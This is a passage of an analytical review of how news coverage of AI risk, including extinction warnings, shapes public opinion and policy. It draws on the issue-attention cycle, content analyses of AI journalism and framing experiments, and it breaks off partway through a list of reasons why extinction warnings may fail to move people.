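In September 2026 several journalists described Coxon's resignation as a political turning point. Lichtenberg wrote in Fortune that the Overton window was "more open than ever on the AI apocalypse narrative" (*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, 2026). He cited Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, who had called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days, and Bernie Sanders, on the left, who was working on a bill to pause AI development. He did not predict that the bill would pass. The title of TIME's cover story, *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026), implies that change will now continue by itself, but the subtitle is more cautious and refers to "the struggle to turn warnings into action".

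An earlier claim of change, in Hashim's *The AI midterms have already begun*, was easier to test. Hashim wrote that "a lot has changed" since 2022, when a well-funded congressional candidate with strong support from effective altruists lost. He did not credit any single event with the change. He treated the congressional campaigns of two state legislators, Alex Bores in New York and Scott Wiener in California, as a test of whether candidates who campaign for AI safety would win grassroots support or lose to the technology industry's money.

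The senators' remarks are weaker evidence than they seem, because Overton's scale ranks policies, and a senator can safely call AI frightening without being able to vote safely for a pause. Lehman also argues that politicians rarely move the window, that they mostly react to social changes that have already happened, and that the most durable policies rest on strong social movements. If so, Cruz's comment shows that fear of AI had become acceptable among his voters, but not that the resignation caused the change.

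### The issue-attention cycle

The best-known argument against expecting dramatic news to change much comes from *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972). Downs claimed that public interest in most American domestic problems rises and falls in a regular sequence, largely regardless of whether the problems are getting worse. He called this five-stage sequence the issue-attention cycle.

1. Before the public notices the problem, it is often at its worst. Some experts are already alarmed.
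2. A dramatic series of events, such as the US riots of 1965 to 1967, suddenly makes people aware of it. They are frightened, but also confident that society can solve it quickly.
3. People gradually realise what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Cars produce smog, for example, but millions of people want to drive.
4. Interest declines. Some people are discouraged, some find the subject too threatening to think about, and others are bored. Usually a newer issue has reached the second stage by then.
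5. The problem receives only occasional bursts of attention. However, the agencies and programmes that governments set up during the second and third stages usually survive.

AI meets some of the conditions that Downs set for this cycle. He expected it for problems that hurt a minority and are caused by arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful group. People who lose work to AI may be such a minority, while users and investors benefit. Extinction risk fits less well because it has no victims yet and would kill everyone.

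Downs's last condition is that the problem is not exciting, or no longer is. Interest in the causes of the riots fell once television stopped showing riots every night. AI models keep acquiring new abilities and causing new incidents, which could keep the subject in the news longer than Downs would expect. Kingdon thought that similar events close together reinforce one another, as two air disasters did in 1978 and 1979. But *The AI Safety community*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that advocates who try to rouse the public after every minor incident may lose credibility for "crying wolf".

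Downs relied on his own impressions of public life. Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested his idea in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* by coding 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. For example, 67% of the activity on the environment came in the 1970s. The peaks came during or just after the periods of greatest public concern, but activity did not fall back to its earlier level. In five policy areas, it was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before.

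The cycle therefore gives only weak support to the claim that events change little. Public attention may fade within months, but an agency created in that time can remain, just as the Superfund law outlasted the alarm over Love Canal. But a count of organisations does not show how much power or money each one had, so some of these changes may have been small.

### Slower influences on opinion

A second sceptical argument is that most people had made up their minds about AI before the events of September 2026. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here*, published that May, reports a poll in which over 70% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly (68% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats). When so many people already agree, a new warning can change few minds. It could still make people who already agree care more about the issue, but polls that measure only agreement would not show this.

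Other polling in the article shows negative views of AI rising from 34% to just over 50% in three years. The average increase was about half a percentage point a month, far too small to detect by comparing one monthly poll with the next. Opinion could have changed gradually, without any single event causing the rise, but two readings three years apart would look the same if it had jumped twice and otherwise stayed flat.

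Axios attributes the hostility to worries about jobs, electricity prices, the environment and the enrichment of the already wealthy. This is a journalist's interpretation, and the polls Axios cites do not measure what caused people's views. Signé describes more systematic evidence from Schiff (2024), who compared discussion of AI on social media with discussion in Congress. Legislators' attention followed public attention on the economic side of AI, but not on its ethical implications. That suggests job losses are more likely than moral arguments to influence Congress, though it does not show which influences the public.

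International figures are also evidence against the idea that warnings decide public opinion. The share of people worldwide who expected AI to do more good than harm rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, even though the most famous warnings had circulated in many countries. Americans were more pessimistic, perhaps because of local conditions. However, the figures predate the incidents of 2026, and people in other countries may have seen less coverage of the warnings.

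Using AI lets people judge it from their own experience, but that experience doesn't necessarily make them more favourable. Young people are among the heaviest users of AI, yet only 18% of those aged 14 to 29 told Gallup that they felt hopeful about it. Finding a chatbot helpful with coursework may lead a student to expect that it will take the job they are studying for.

These influences also depend partly on the news. A household can see that its electricity bill has gone up, but it probably learns from a journalist or a politician that a data centre might be responsible. The sceptics therefore have a stronger case when they doubt the influence of extinction warnings than when they doubt the influence of the media in general.

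### Events that meet existing discontent

Lichtenberg takes a position between these two views. He compares Coxon's post, which drew more than 100 million views within days, with posts about earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million. The arguments were similar, so Lichtenberg attributes the difference largely to anger about data centres that had built up by September.

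Kingdon and Birkland both support the general idea. Kingdon thought that even major events might not hold attention unless they reinforced something "already in the back of people's minds". He gave the example of the CAT scanner, an expensive medical machine that became a symbol of rising health costs because people already sensed that costs were out of control. Birkland concludes that focusing events can break deadlocks and speed up existing trends but do not create new politics by themselves, which also fairly describes Three Mile Island.

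This explanation does not easily account for Sharma's resignation, which reached a small audience even though it came in February 2026, just as polls began to show majorities against data centres. The discontent may have needed several more months to build. Or discontent may be necessary but not enough, and Coxon's post may also have benefited from the public support of Anthropic researchers. Lichtenberg also allows for luck, since a post that happens to become visible early can set off an availability cascade.

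View counts are also a poor measure of political effect. They measure how often a post appears on a screen, whether or not anyone believes it. Someone angry about an electricity bill might share an attack on Anthropic without thinking that AI will kill anyone.

### What each view predicts

All three positions can explain almost any outcome after the fact. Their proponents can say that an event created an opportunity for a law if one passes, or that the opportunity ended if none does. The positions are more useful as predictions about what should happen after a widely reported warning or accident. Proponents mostly did not give dates or numbers, so the entries below are inferences from their arguments.

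| Time and measure | One event can change politics | Events change little | Events work where discontent exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week: polls | Worry rises by clearly more than sampling error, and more people name AI as a top issue | Worry hardly moves; salience may rise briefly | Worry and salience rise mainly among people already unhappy with AI |
| One week: news volume | Sharp rise | Sharp rise | Sharp rise |
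| One week: legislation | New proposals aimed at the danger in the news | Statements by politicians | Sponsors of existing bills cite the event |
| Two months: polls | Most of the rise remains | Answers return to the earlier trend | The rise lasts among the discontented and fades elsewhere |
| Two months: news volume | Well above the earlier level | Near the earlier level | Lower than at the peak, but high where local disputes continue |
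| Two months: legislation | Hearings, and sponsors from both parties | Bills stall as their costs become clear | Bills drafted before the event move forward |
| One year: polls | A new, higher level of worry and salience | The same slow trend as before | The earlier trend, but steeper |
| One year: news volume | Severe AI risks are a regular subject | Occasional revivals of interest | New peaks when an incident coincides with a grievance |
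| One year: legislation | Laws that had no chance before the event | Few laws, mostly about jobs or electricity, and perhaps a small new agency | Laws already under discussion pass sooner |

The amount of news coverage in the first week does not show which of the three views is right, although it is usually the evidence commentators have when they announce a turning point. Polls taken two months after an event are more informative. For Coxon's resignation, however, the congressional elections of November 2026 took place eight weeks later, which complicates the comparison with earlier polls. Campaign news could have pushed AI out of the headlines even if people were still worried about it.

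Researchers cannot check the one-year predictions for this event until September 2027, and Birkland's two-year period ends in September 2028. By then other incidents will probably have affected opinion too. Researchers can test sooner whether discontent matters by comparing counties. If it does, worry should have risen more after the resignation in counties that already had a dispute over a data centre than in similar counties that did not.

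## What news coverage of AI says and whom it quotes

Researchers have coded tens of thousands of articles about AI, most of them in English, and the results partly support two different criticisms of the coverage. Critics of AI panic say that it contains a great deal of alarm and that a large share of stories are about extinction, while critics of hype say that the stories are friendly and built on company sources.

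### Coverage before ChatGPT

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) examines thirty years of New York Times coverage, using more than 8,000 paragraphs about AI that paid online workers annotated. Discussion of AI rose sharply after 2009. It was more optimistic than pessimistic overall, although worries about loss of control and other harms grew in the later years.

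*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) examined a random sample of 399 articles from five US newspapers, published between January 2009 and September 2018 and coded by three graduate students. Business was the most common main topic. Almost 65% of the articles quoted someone from a company, while 29% quoted a scientist. Benefits appeared in 53% of the articles and risks in 48%. Threats were the main topic of 34 articles, or about 9%. Reporters described lost jobs and privacy problems quite specifically, but threats to human existence only in vague terms.

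Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018) showed that industry announcements also drove British coverage. They found that right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and national security, while left-leaning outlets emphasised discrimination and privacy. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) describes another study by Brennen and colleagues, which covered thirty years of US and UK news. In that coverage, ten scholars received 70% of the media attention given to AI experts, and only 6% of the experts were women.

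*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) gives the last detailed picture of news coverage before ChatGPT. Its coders read 208 articles that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. Of these, 46% gave more weight to AI's benefits than to its drawbacks, and 37% did the reverse. The most common complaint, made in 53% of the articles, was that AI did not work well enough. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and five mentioned mass job losses. Hardly any used the term "superintelligence", and those that did tended to criticise it as unrealistic.

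Grand promises about AI were also rare, and articles more often said that it had fallen short of earlier promises. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that journalists simply repeat what companies tell them. In hindsight, these newspapers were too skeptical of AI, because ChatGPT came out five months after the sample ended and AI models have improved greatly since then.

### How tone varies with the people quoted

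Vicsek and colleagues also compared the tone of articles that quoted different kinds of people. An article can appear in more than one row of this table.

| Whom the article quotes | Articles | Mostly about costs | Mostly about benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company employees | 155 | 30% | 51% |
| Researchers and other experts outside companies | 134 | 34% | 43% |
| Former company employees | 32 | 56% | 31% |
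| Government officials and politicians | 35 | 63% | 14% |
| Activists | 8 | 88% | 13% |
| Only people with a stake in the AI product | 52 | 21% | 71% |
| Only people without a stake, or nobody | 41 | 71% | 12% |

The clearest contrast is between people with a stake in the product and everyone else. University researchers often praised systems they were building themselves, so counting them as independent academics would miss their stake.

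These figures don't prove that quoting a company makes a story friendlier. The subject of a story may determine both its tone and its sources, since a reporter covering a product launch will call the product's makers and one investigating a biased algorithm will call its critics. Journalists can also disagree with everyone they quote. Among New York Times articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% still emphasised costs, compared with 7% at the Wall Street Journal.

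### The warnings of 2023

Three events in the spring of 2023 gave reporters a reason to write about severe AI risks. In an open letter in March, the Future of Life Institute asked labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. On 1 May the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, released a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

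The signatures make it harder to classify coverage as either alarm or promotion. A story that quoted OpenAI's Sam Altman on the statement had an industry source and an extinction warning in the same sentence.

To measure how news coverage of AI changed around ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published between six months before the release and six months after it. The articles came from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the Times of India. They used a language model to label the situation described in each sentence about AI, such as a warning or a risk.

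The share of articles with some language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Some of that increase could be because articles also came to mention AI more often (11.8 times on average, up from 8.8), which gave each article more chances to include such language. But danger's share of the labels also rose, from 1.76% to 2.19%, and warnings became about three times as common.

The number of articles grew far more than the share that used language of danger. The average rose from 132 a month before ChatGPT to 842 after it. Based on the shares above, articles with language of danger rose from about 50 a month to about 377, and those without it from about 82 to 465. Someone who read these sites would have seen many more alarming stories even if editors had become no more inclined to alarm. The growth may be somewhat overstated, because Ryazanov and colleagues found the articles through Google, which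 may favour recent pages.

Two of the researchers also read 400 of the sentences about danger, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. Most of the change came from specific problems such as fraud and cheating in exams. Broad or unspecified threats roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one researcher's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. The rise in these threats is the best evidence for the charge of panic, because readers can do little with a warning if they aren't told what might go wrong.

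However, the study cannot show how the news covered extinction risk. Ryazanov and colleagues did not count it separately, and their sample ends on 31 May 2023, one day after the Statement on AI Risk was published.

### How often the news mentions extinction

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) analysed 42,853 English-language news articles about AI from 27 countries, dated January 2022 to October 2024. They drew the articles from an international news database, excluding unsuitable sites and articles they could not download, often because of paywalls. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find and summarise the harms in each article. It found at least one harm in 16,312 articles (38%).

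Two of the researchers then sorted 1,060 of the summaries into categories by hand, agreeing almost perfectly, and GPT-4o sorted the rest. The model did badly on some categories, so the researchers kept only the six in which it found at least 70% of what the human coders had found. The last column of the table is calculated from their totals.

| Category | Examples | Share of articles that report harms | Share of all AI articles |
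|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, election misinformation | 50.6% | 19.3% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy breaches, discrimination | 32.9% | 12.5% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, harm to mental health | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| Content safety | Abusive images, hate speech | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% | 0.7% |

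Existential risk ranked fifth of six categories, appearing in fewer than 3% of articles about AI. The share for extinction alone must be lower, because the category also includes wars that follow from a loss of control. Allaham and colleagues describe existential risk as a small but not insignificant part of the coverage and see little sign that doomsday talk had taken over the news.

The shares in this count are approximate because, for some categories, GPT-4o included many summaries that the human coders had put elsewhere. The sample also leaves out most subscription newspapers. Every article counts equally, whether it mentions extinction in the headline or in one sentence near the end, and whether it is a Time cover story or a wire report on a local site.

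The figure also does not show a trend, because it pools almost three years. Vicsek and colleagues found few mentions of extinction in 2021 and 2022. The subject may have been rarer then, but the samples are hard to compare, because theirs came from three elite newspapers whose paywalls would have kept most of their articles out of the later sample. None of these counts shows how much the share of stories about extinction changed in 2023, although that change is the figure most relevant to the argument over panic.

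Coders can also miss fears that a reporter expresses through a comparison. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers in which comparing AI to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change was a common theme. The researchers see these comparisons as expressions of existential fear. A reader may well get the same message from them as from the word "extinction".

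### Differences between outlets and countries

Allaham and colleagues found that right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles about AI harms, compared with 6.8% for left-wing outlets. They classified the outlets using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent website. Left-wing outlets mentioned environmental harm more often, in 2.4% of these articles compared with 0.7% for right-wing outlets. Outlets rated least biased reported fewer risks of almost every kind. The sample ends a year before Sacks accused Anthropic of fearmongering, and right-wing outlets may have changed their coverage since Trump's circle began to call the danger a hoax.

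In a second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) looked more closely at six countries over the same period: the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. GPT-4o found harms in 12,385 articles and sorted them into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of risks. Its labels matched those of human coders much better with these categories than with those of the 27-country study.

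Socioeconomic and environmental harms were the most common in US (37%) and South African (45%) coverage. British and Australian outlets wrote most about deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. Extinction has no category of its own in this scheme and falls under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That category covers 20% of the US articles about harms but also includes everyday errors, so it is a poor measure of fear of extinction.

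The US part of the sample has 7,893 articles from 69 outlets. Deliberate misuse appeared in 43% of articles from right-wing outlets and 36% of those from left-wing outlets. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36% and 25% respectively, but the two groups covered different examples. Right-wing outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives, while left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour. In covering system failures, left-wing outlets focused on weak safeguards and limited abilities, while right-wing outlets wrote more about AI that might destroy humanity or escape control. Only about 460 of the articles came from right-wing outlets, so a few prolific websites could account for much of the difference.

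Negative coverage of AI may also reflect how journalists in a country write in general. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 on other subjects. The articles were published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini classified each article's tone and the lesson it conveyed. In North America, 33% of the articles about AI were negative, more than twice the share in any other region. But the share was even higher, at 41%, among North American articles on other subjects.

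North American articles were also more likely to draw a cautionary lesson about AI, by 15 percentage points. The gap shrank to 5 points once Piper and Pearman adjusted for those articles' more negative tone. That adjustment may remove too much, since worry about AI could itself make an article negative. The comparison group is also odd, because it consists of articles that turned up in the search for AI but were not about it, including stories about Air India. Even so, the result counts against the idea that American journalists single out AI for alarm.

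### Coverage in 2025 and 2026

Recent counts show that news coverage of AI is favourable but becoming less so. Danish business coverage was still more favourable than critical in 2025, when 47% of 498 articles about AI in Danish companies were positive and 32% were neutral, according to Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026).

The widest count for 2026 comes from CARMA, a media-measurement firm whose report also includes advice for public relations staff. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) analysed 6,006 articles published between January and June by 500 leading outlets in 45 markets. The share of positive articles fell from 57% in 2025 to 47%, and the share of negative ones rose from 13% to 28%. References to opportunities still outnumbered references to risks by two to one. But the 2025 figures come from 37 markets, so the newly added countries may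 explain part of the change.

Ethical concerns made up 32% of the objections to AI in these articles and job losses 13%. Market power, military use and privacy came next, each under 10%. The leading risk in 2025 was AI that operates without meaningful human oversight, but cybercrime, misinformation, autonomous weapons and surveillance overtook it in 2026. Sanchis also tracked 16 recurring storylines. The top four were AI's productivity gains, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner and the arms race between countries, and "AI as an existential threat" ranked below them.

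Company executives still supplied most of the commentary. Chief executives made up 30% of the commentators and other senior executives 25%, compared with 22% for regulators, 14% for academics and 3% for NGOs and think tanks. The report's summary gives chief executives "almost half", which does not match its chart, so these figures are somewhat uncertain. Stories that featured chief executives were more positive than those with any other group. But 11% of the coverage of chief executives concerned layoffs, and more than half of the layoff coverage was negative.

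Anthropic's share of the coverage of AI companies rose from 4% in 2025 to 17% in the first half of 2026, second only to OpenAI's 21%. Amodei's share of the coverage of AI leaders was also 17%, up from the 4% that CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* gives for 2025. Sanchis attributes the rise to Anthropic's disputes with the US government over export controls and military AI. Anthropic had been warning about AI for years with much less attention, which suggests that reporters respond more to conflict than to warnings.

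All of this coverage came before Coxon's resignation in September 2026, so it can serve as a baseline for later counts.

### Who pays for AI coverage

Several publishers license their articles to AI companies they report on. The Associated Press licensed part of its archive to OpenAI in July 2023. Axel Springer, which owns Politico and Business Insider, signed an agreement with OpenAI that December, and News Corp signed one in May 2024. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported that its parent company's deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years.

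Other publishers went to court, including the New York Times, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had used millions of its articles to train AI models without permission. OpenAI replied that training on publicly available material is fair use, which US copyright law allows without a licence. In 2025 the Times agreed to license its articles to Amazon, so it does not oppose licensing as such.

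Donors also pay for some reporting. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places fellows in newsrooms and pays their stipends, partly with money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder with roots in effective altruism. AI labs give money too, including OpenAI, which granted $5 million in 2023 to the American Journalism Project, a supporter of local news, largely so that newsrooms could experiment with AI.

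A publisher that depends on a lab's payments may cover it less critically, while one suing a lab has a reason to portray it as a thief. Weiss-Blatt's complaint about the donors behind AI warnings also applies to donors who pay reporters' wages. The usual reply is that editors decide what to publish without consulting the commercial side or the donors, and many outlets disclose their ties. Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, has told readers that Vox's parent company has an agreement with OpenAI and that the foundation of an early Anthropic investor helps fund the section. Disclosure lets readers judge the risk of bias, but it does not remove any bias that exists.

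None of the content analyses above compares outlets by their financial ties, and a simple comparison today would mislead because differences in coverage may predate those ties. The Wall Street Journal's owner has a deal with OpenAI, while the New York Times is suing the company. In the articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied, all from before the deal and the lawsuit, benefits outweighed costs in 58% of the Journal's articles and 38% of the Times's. A fair test would follow each outlet from before its deal or lawsuit to after it, alongside outlets that had neither. Grants are harder to test, since a donor may choose reporters who were already worried about AI.

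### How the two criticisms compare with the counts

The charge of panic best fits the first half of 2023, when readers of popular news sites saw several times as many alarming articles as before and a growing share of the dangers described were vague. It fits coverage in general less well. Extinction appeared in under 3% of the articles about AI in the 27-country sample, and opportunities outnumbered risks even in 2026. Weiss-Blatt could answer that a few striking stories affect readers more than hundreds of dull ones about productivity, but counting articles can't test that claim.

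The evidence on sources favors critics who say the news hypes AI. People from companies appeared in most of the articles studied by Chuan and colleagues and by Vicsek and colleagues, and executives made up more than half of the commentators in 2026. But the critics' claim that coverage is uncritical has weakened. It was already doubtful for elite US newspapers in 2021 and 2022, which often complained that AI did not work, and the share of negative articles doubled between 2025 and 2026.

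Neither charge can be settled with the existing data, partly because each team used its own categories. A decisive count would apply one set of categories to every month from 2022 onwards, include subscription newspapers, and weight each article by its number of readers. Coders would record claims about extinction separately from claims about other severe harms, and note whether the extinction claim appeared in the headline and whether the article endorsed, disputed or merely reported it. For each person quoted, they would record the employer, any financial stake and what the person said. They would code coverage of a second subject, such as nuclear power or new medicines, in the same way to show how much alarm is normal.

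Even that count could not show whether the fear is unwarranted. A 3% share of articles may be too high if the chance of extinction is negligible, or far too low if the chance is as great as many AI researchers think.

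## What experiments show about the effect of reading AI news

Content analyses show how often the news mentions extinction, but researchers need experiments to find out whether reading about it changes anyone's mind. Experiments on AI news have mostly found modest effects a few minutes after reading. Researchers have rarely followed up with participants to see how much of the effect lasted.

### Whether extinction stories reduce concern about other harms

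Critics of hype and critics of AI panic both complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

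In each experiment, one group saw five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups saw five about AI's present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes are within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

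The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. With that many, some would appear to be confirmed by chance, so the last column gives the result after a statistical correction.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
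| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made existential harm seem more plausible, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in February they slightly increased it. The best evidence that they distract people from present harms is a 0.42-point drop in that concern in May. The drop did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and each participant rated more statements. But the June participants were all American, so if the drop came mainly from the British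 half of the May sample, it would not have appeared in June.

Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to, even if they had just read about extinction.

These results are evidence against the idea that worrying about one AI risk makes readers worry less about another, but they don't test whether coverage of one risk displaces coverage of another. A newspaper that runs an extinction story on its front page may drop one about biased hiring software, which its readers then never see. A legislature can also hold only a limited number of hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

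Experiments with a single exposure also cannot measure the effect of years of coverage. Hoes and Gilardi's participants saw five headlines in one sitting and answered questions immediately afterwards. The small effect may have disappeared by the next day or grown with each new story. Most people in the control group had probably already seen extinction headlines by 2024, so the experiments measured the effect of seeing five more.

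### How much one article changes opinion

Longer and more one-sided texts can have larger effects. In May 2024, researchers divided a census-matched sample of about 3,000 US adults into three groups. One group read a 426-word mock news article titled "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", about better diagnoses, safer streets and lessons tailored to each child. Another read an article of similar length that covered the same subjects but stressed the dangers, such as students who never learn to write. The control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI, which the other two groups also saw.

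The positive article raised participants' average rating of whether AI would be good or bad for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, while the negative article lowered it by 0.80. When participants weighed AI's benefits against its risks, the positive article raised their ratings by 0.24 points and the negative one lowered them by 0.67. The negative article also increased agreement that scientists should understand the problems of new AI applications before releasing them, and reduced faith in science generally.

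The effect on policy views was smaller. The negative article raised the importance people gave to federal regulation of AI by 0.21 points, while the positive article did not lower it. The results partly support Weiss-Blatt's claim that alarming coverage creates demand for rules, although the negative article was about everyday harms rather than extinction. They don't support the fear that friendly coverage makes people want less regulation.

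The size of these effects depends partly on the design. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article page, but they couldn't apply the same filter to the control group, which had no article to read. The results therefore describe fairly patient readers, while many people who come across a news story online read only the headline. Comparing patient readers with a control group that includes impatient people may also distort the effect in either direction.

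Reading a single sentence about AI had little effect on support for it in an earlier experiment by Bingaman and colleagues (2021). Support was 59% among participants who read a hopeful sentence, 55% among those who read that AI "could spell the end of humanity", and 58% among those who read neither. The experiment also varied the pictures beside the text. According to Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, support was highest when the hopeful sentence appeared with friendly robots and lowest when the gloomy one appeared with menacing film characters such as Skynet, which tries to wipe out humanity in the Terminator films. A news story about extinction may thus have more effect on people who already have such images in mind.

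The mock articles of May 2024 each contained several arguments, so it is impossible to tell which of them changed people's minds. In *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, Mitts and Raviv (2024) use a design better suited to that question. They randomly varied both the content and the source of messages in a representative US survey, which lets them separate the effect of an argument from the effect of the person making it. The messages cover racial bias in decision-making, automation at work and the social effects of language models, all prominent themes in the coverage they analysed from 2022 and 2023. None is about extinction. Their outcomes include support for AI regulation and "quasi-behavioral" measures, which are closer to political action than opinions are.

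### Reactions to an article and opinions of the technology

Readers can react strongly to an article without changing their view of its subject much. Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle tested this in *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) with 1,151 people in Germany, most of them employed. Each participant read one of six short newspaper articles about robots that work alongside people in factories. There was one positive and one negative article on each of three topics, which were jobs, safety and workers' autonomy. The positive safety article, for example, reported that severe injuries could fall by 30%, and the negative one reported that they could rise by 30%.

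Participants first rated the article and then the robots. Whether the article was positive or negative accounted for about 38% of the variation in a combined measure of the article ratings, but only about 5% in the same kind of measure for the robots. After a positive article, the average score for the robots' overall value was 60.0 out of 100, compared with 56.8 after a negative one. Perceived benefits were 64.8 and 62.8. The largest gap was in perceived safety, at 61.4 and 55.8. (The paper calls this scale "perceived risks", but its higher scores stand for greater safety.)

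The framing changed readers' opinions of the technology a little and their opinions of the article a great deal. The experiment had no control group, so these differences combine the effects of the positive and negative versions. Reading one article, compared with reading none, might have changed the scores by only half as much.

Participants found the negative articles more frightening and colder, but not more interesting. This is weak evidence against the claim that editors gain readers by alarming them, because participants were paid to read about factory robots. People choosing between a story about doom and one about productivity might click differently.

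Negative articles also led participants to give the robots' perceived benefits less weight when they perceived the risk as high. Among participants who had read a positive article, perceived benefits raised the robots' overall value by about the same amount whatever the perceived risk. If this carries over to AI models, a lab that responds to a frightening story by listing its products' benefits will persuade few of the people the story frightened, and would do better to address the danger itself.

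### What remains after several days

In a 2023 experiment, Yotam Margalit of King's College London and Shir Raviv of Tel Aviv University returned to their participants after several days. The experiment, summarised in King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026), took place on an online platform for small paid tasks. They first surveyed American workers about whether algorithms should replace human officials in decisions such as where to send police patrols and who gets food stamps or parole. They then hired the workers for what looked like an ordinary job.

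As part of the job, workers rated eight expert comments as positive or negative. Some received mostly favourable comments about AI, others received mostly critical ones, and a third group read about fashion trends. Four to seven days later, a different employer invited everyone to a seemingly unrelated survey that repeated the questions about algorithms, and 1,502 completed it. Hiding the connection matters because participants who recognise an experiment may give the answers they think the researchers want.

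Opinions changed in the direction of the comments people had read. Support for using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction was 12 percentage points higher among those who had read favourable comments, and 8 points lower among those who had read critical ones, than among those who had read nothing about AI. This was one of the largest changes. Opinions changed little on parole and restraining orders, where most people opposed algorithms from the start.

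Workers who had been skeptical of AI became more favourable after reading about its benefits, so people did not accept only information that matched their existing beliefs. Overall, favourable comments had more effect than critical ones, the opposite of the result for the mock articles of May 2024. The two experiments used different questions, and only 15% of these workers were familiar with ChatGPT in early 2023. Whether good or bad news about AI has more effect may depend on what people have already heard.

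The experiment also tested whether direct experience changes political opinions. Some workers learned that an algorithm had assigned their task, and others that a human manager had. Those assigned by the algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort, but their views on AI in government did not change, even when the algorithm had denied them better-paid work. This counts against the argument that people judge AI mainly from their own use of it, although a brief task is a much milder experience than losing a job to AI.

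The result shows that information about AI can still affect opinions after several days, at least among people paid to read it closely. People read most news less carefully. The workers had to classify each comment and explain which was the most persuasive, so they probably remembered more than they would have from reading an article on a phone.

### Whether extinction warnings move people to act

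Safety advocates disagree about whether extinction is a good subject for a public campaign. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that it is not, though they accept that the danger is real. They want the public to demand rules for AI, and think warnings of extinction have failed to achieve this for three psychological reasons.

1. People avoid reminders of their own death. A message as stark as "everyone dies" may catch their attention, but they then defend themselves by dismissing it.
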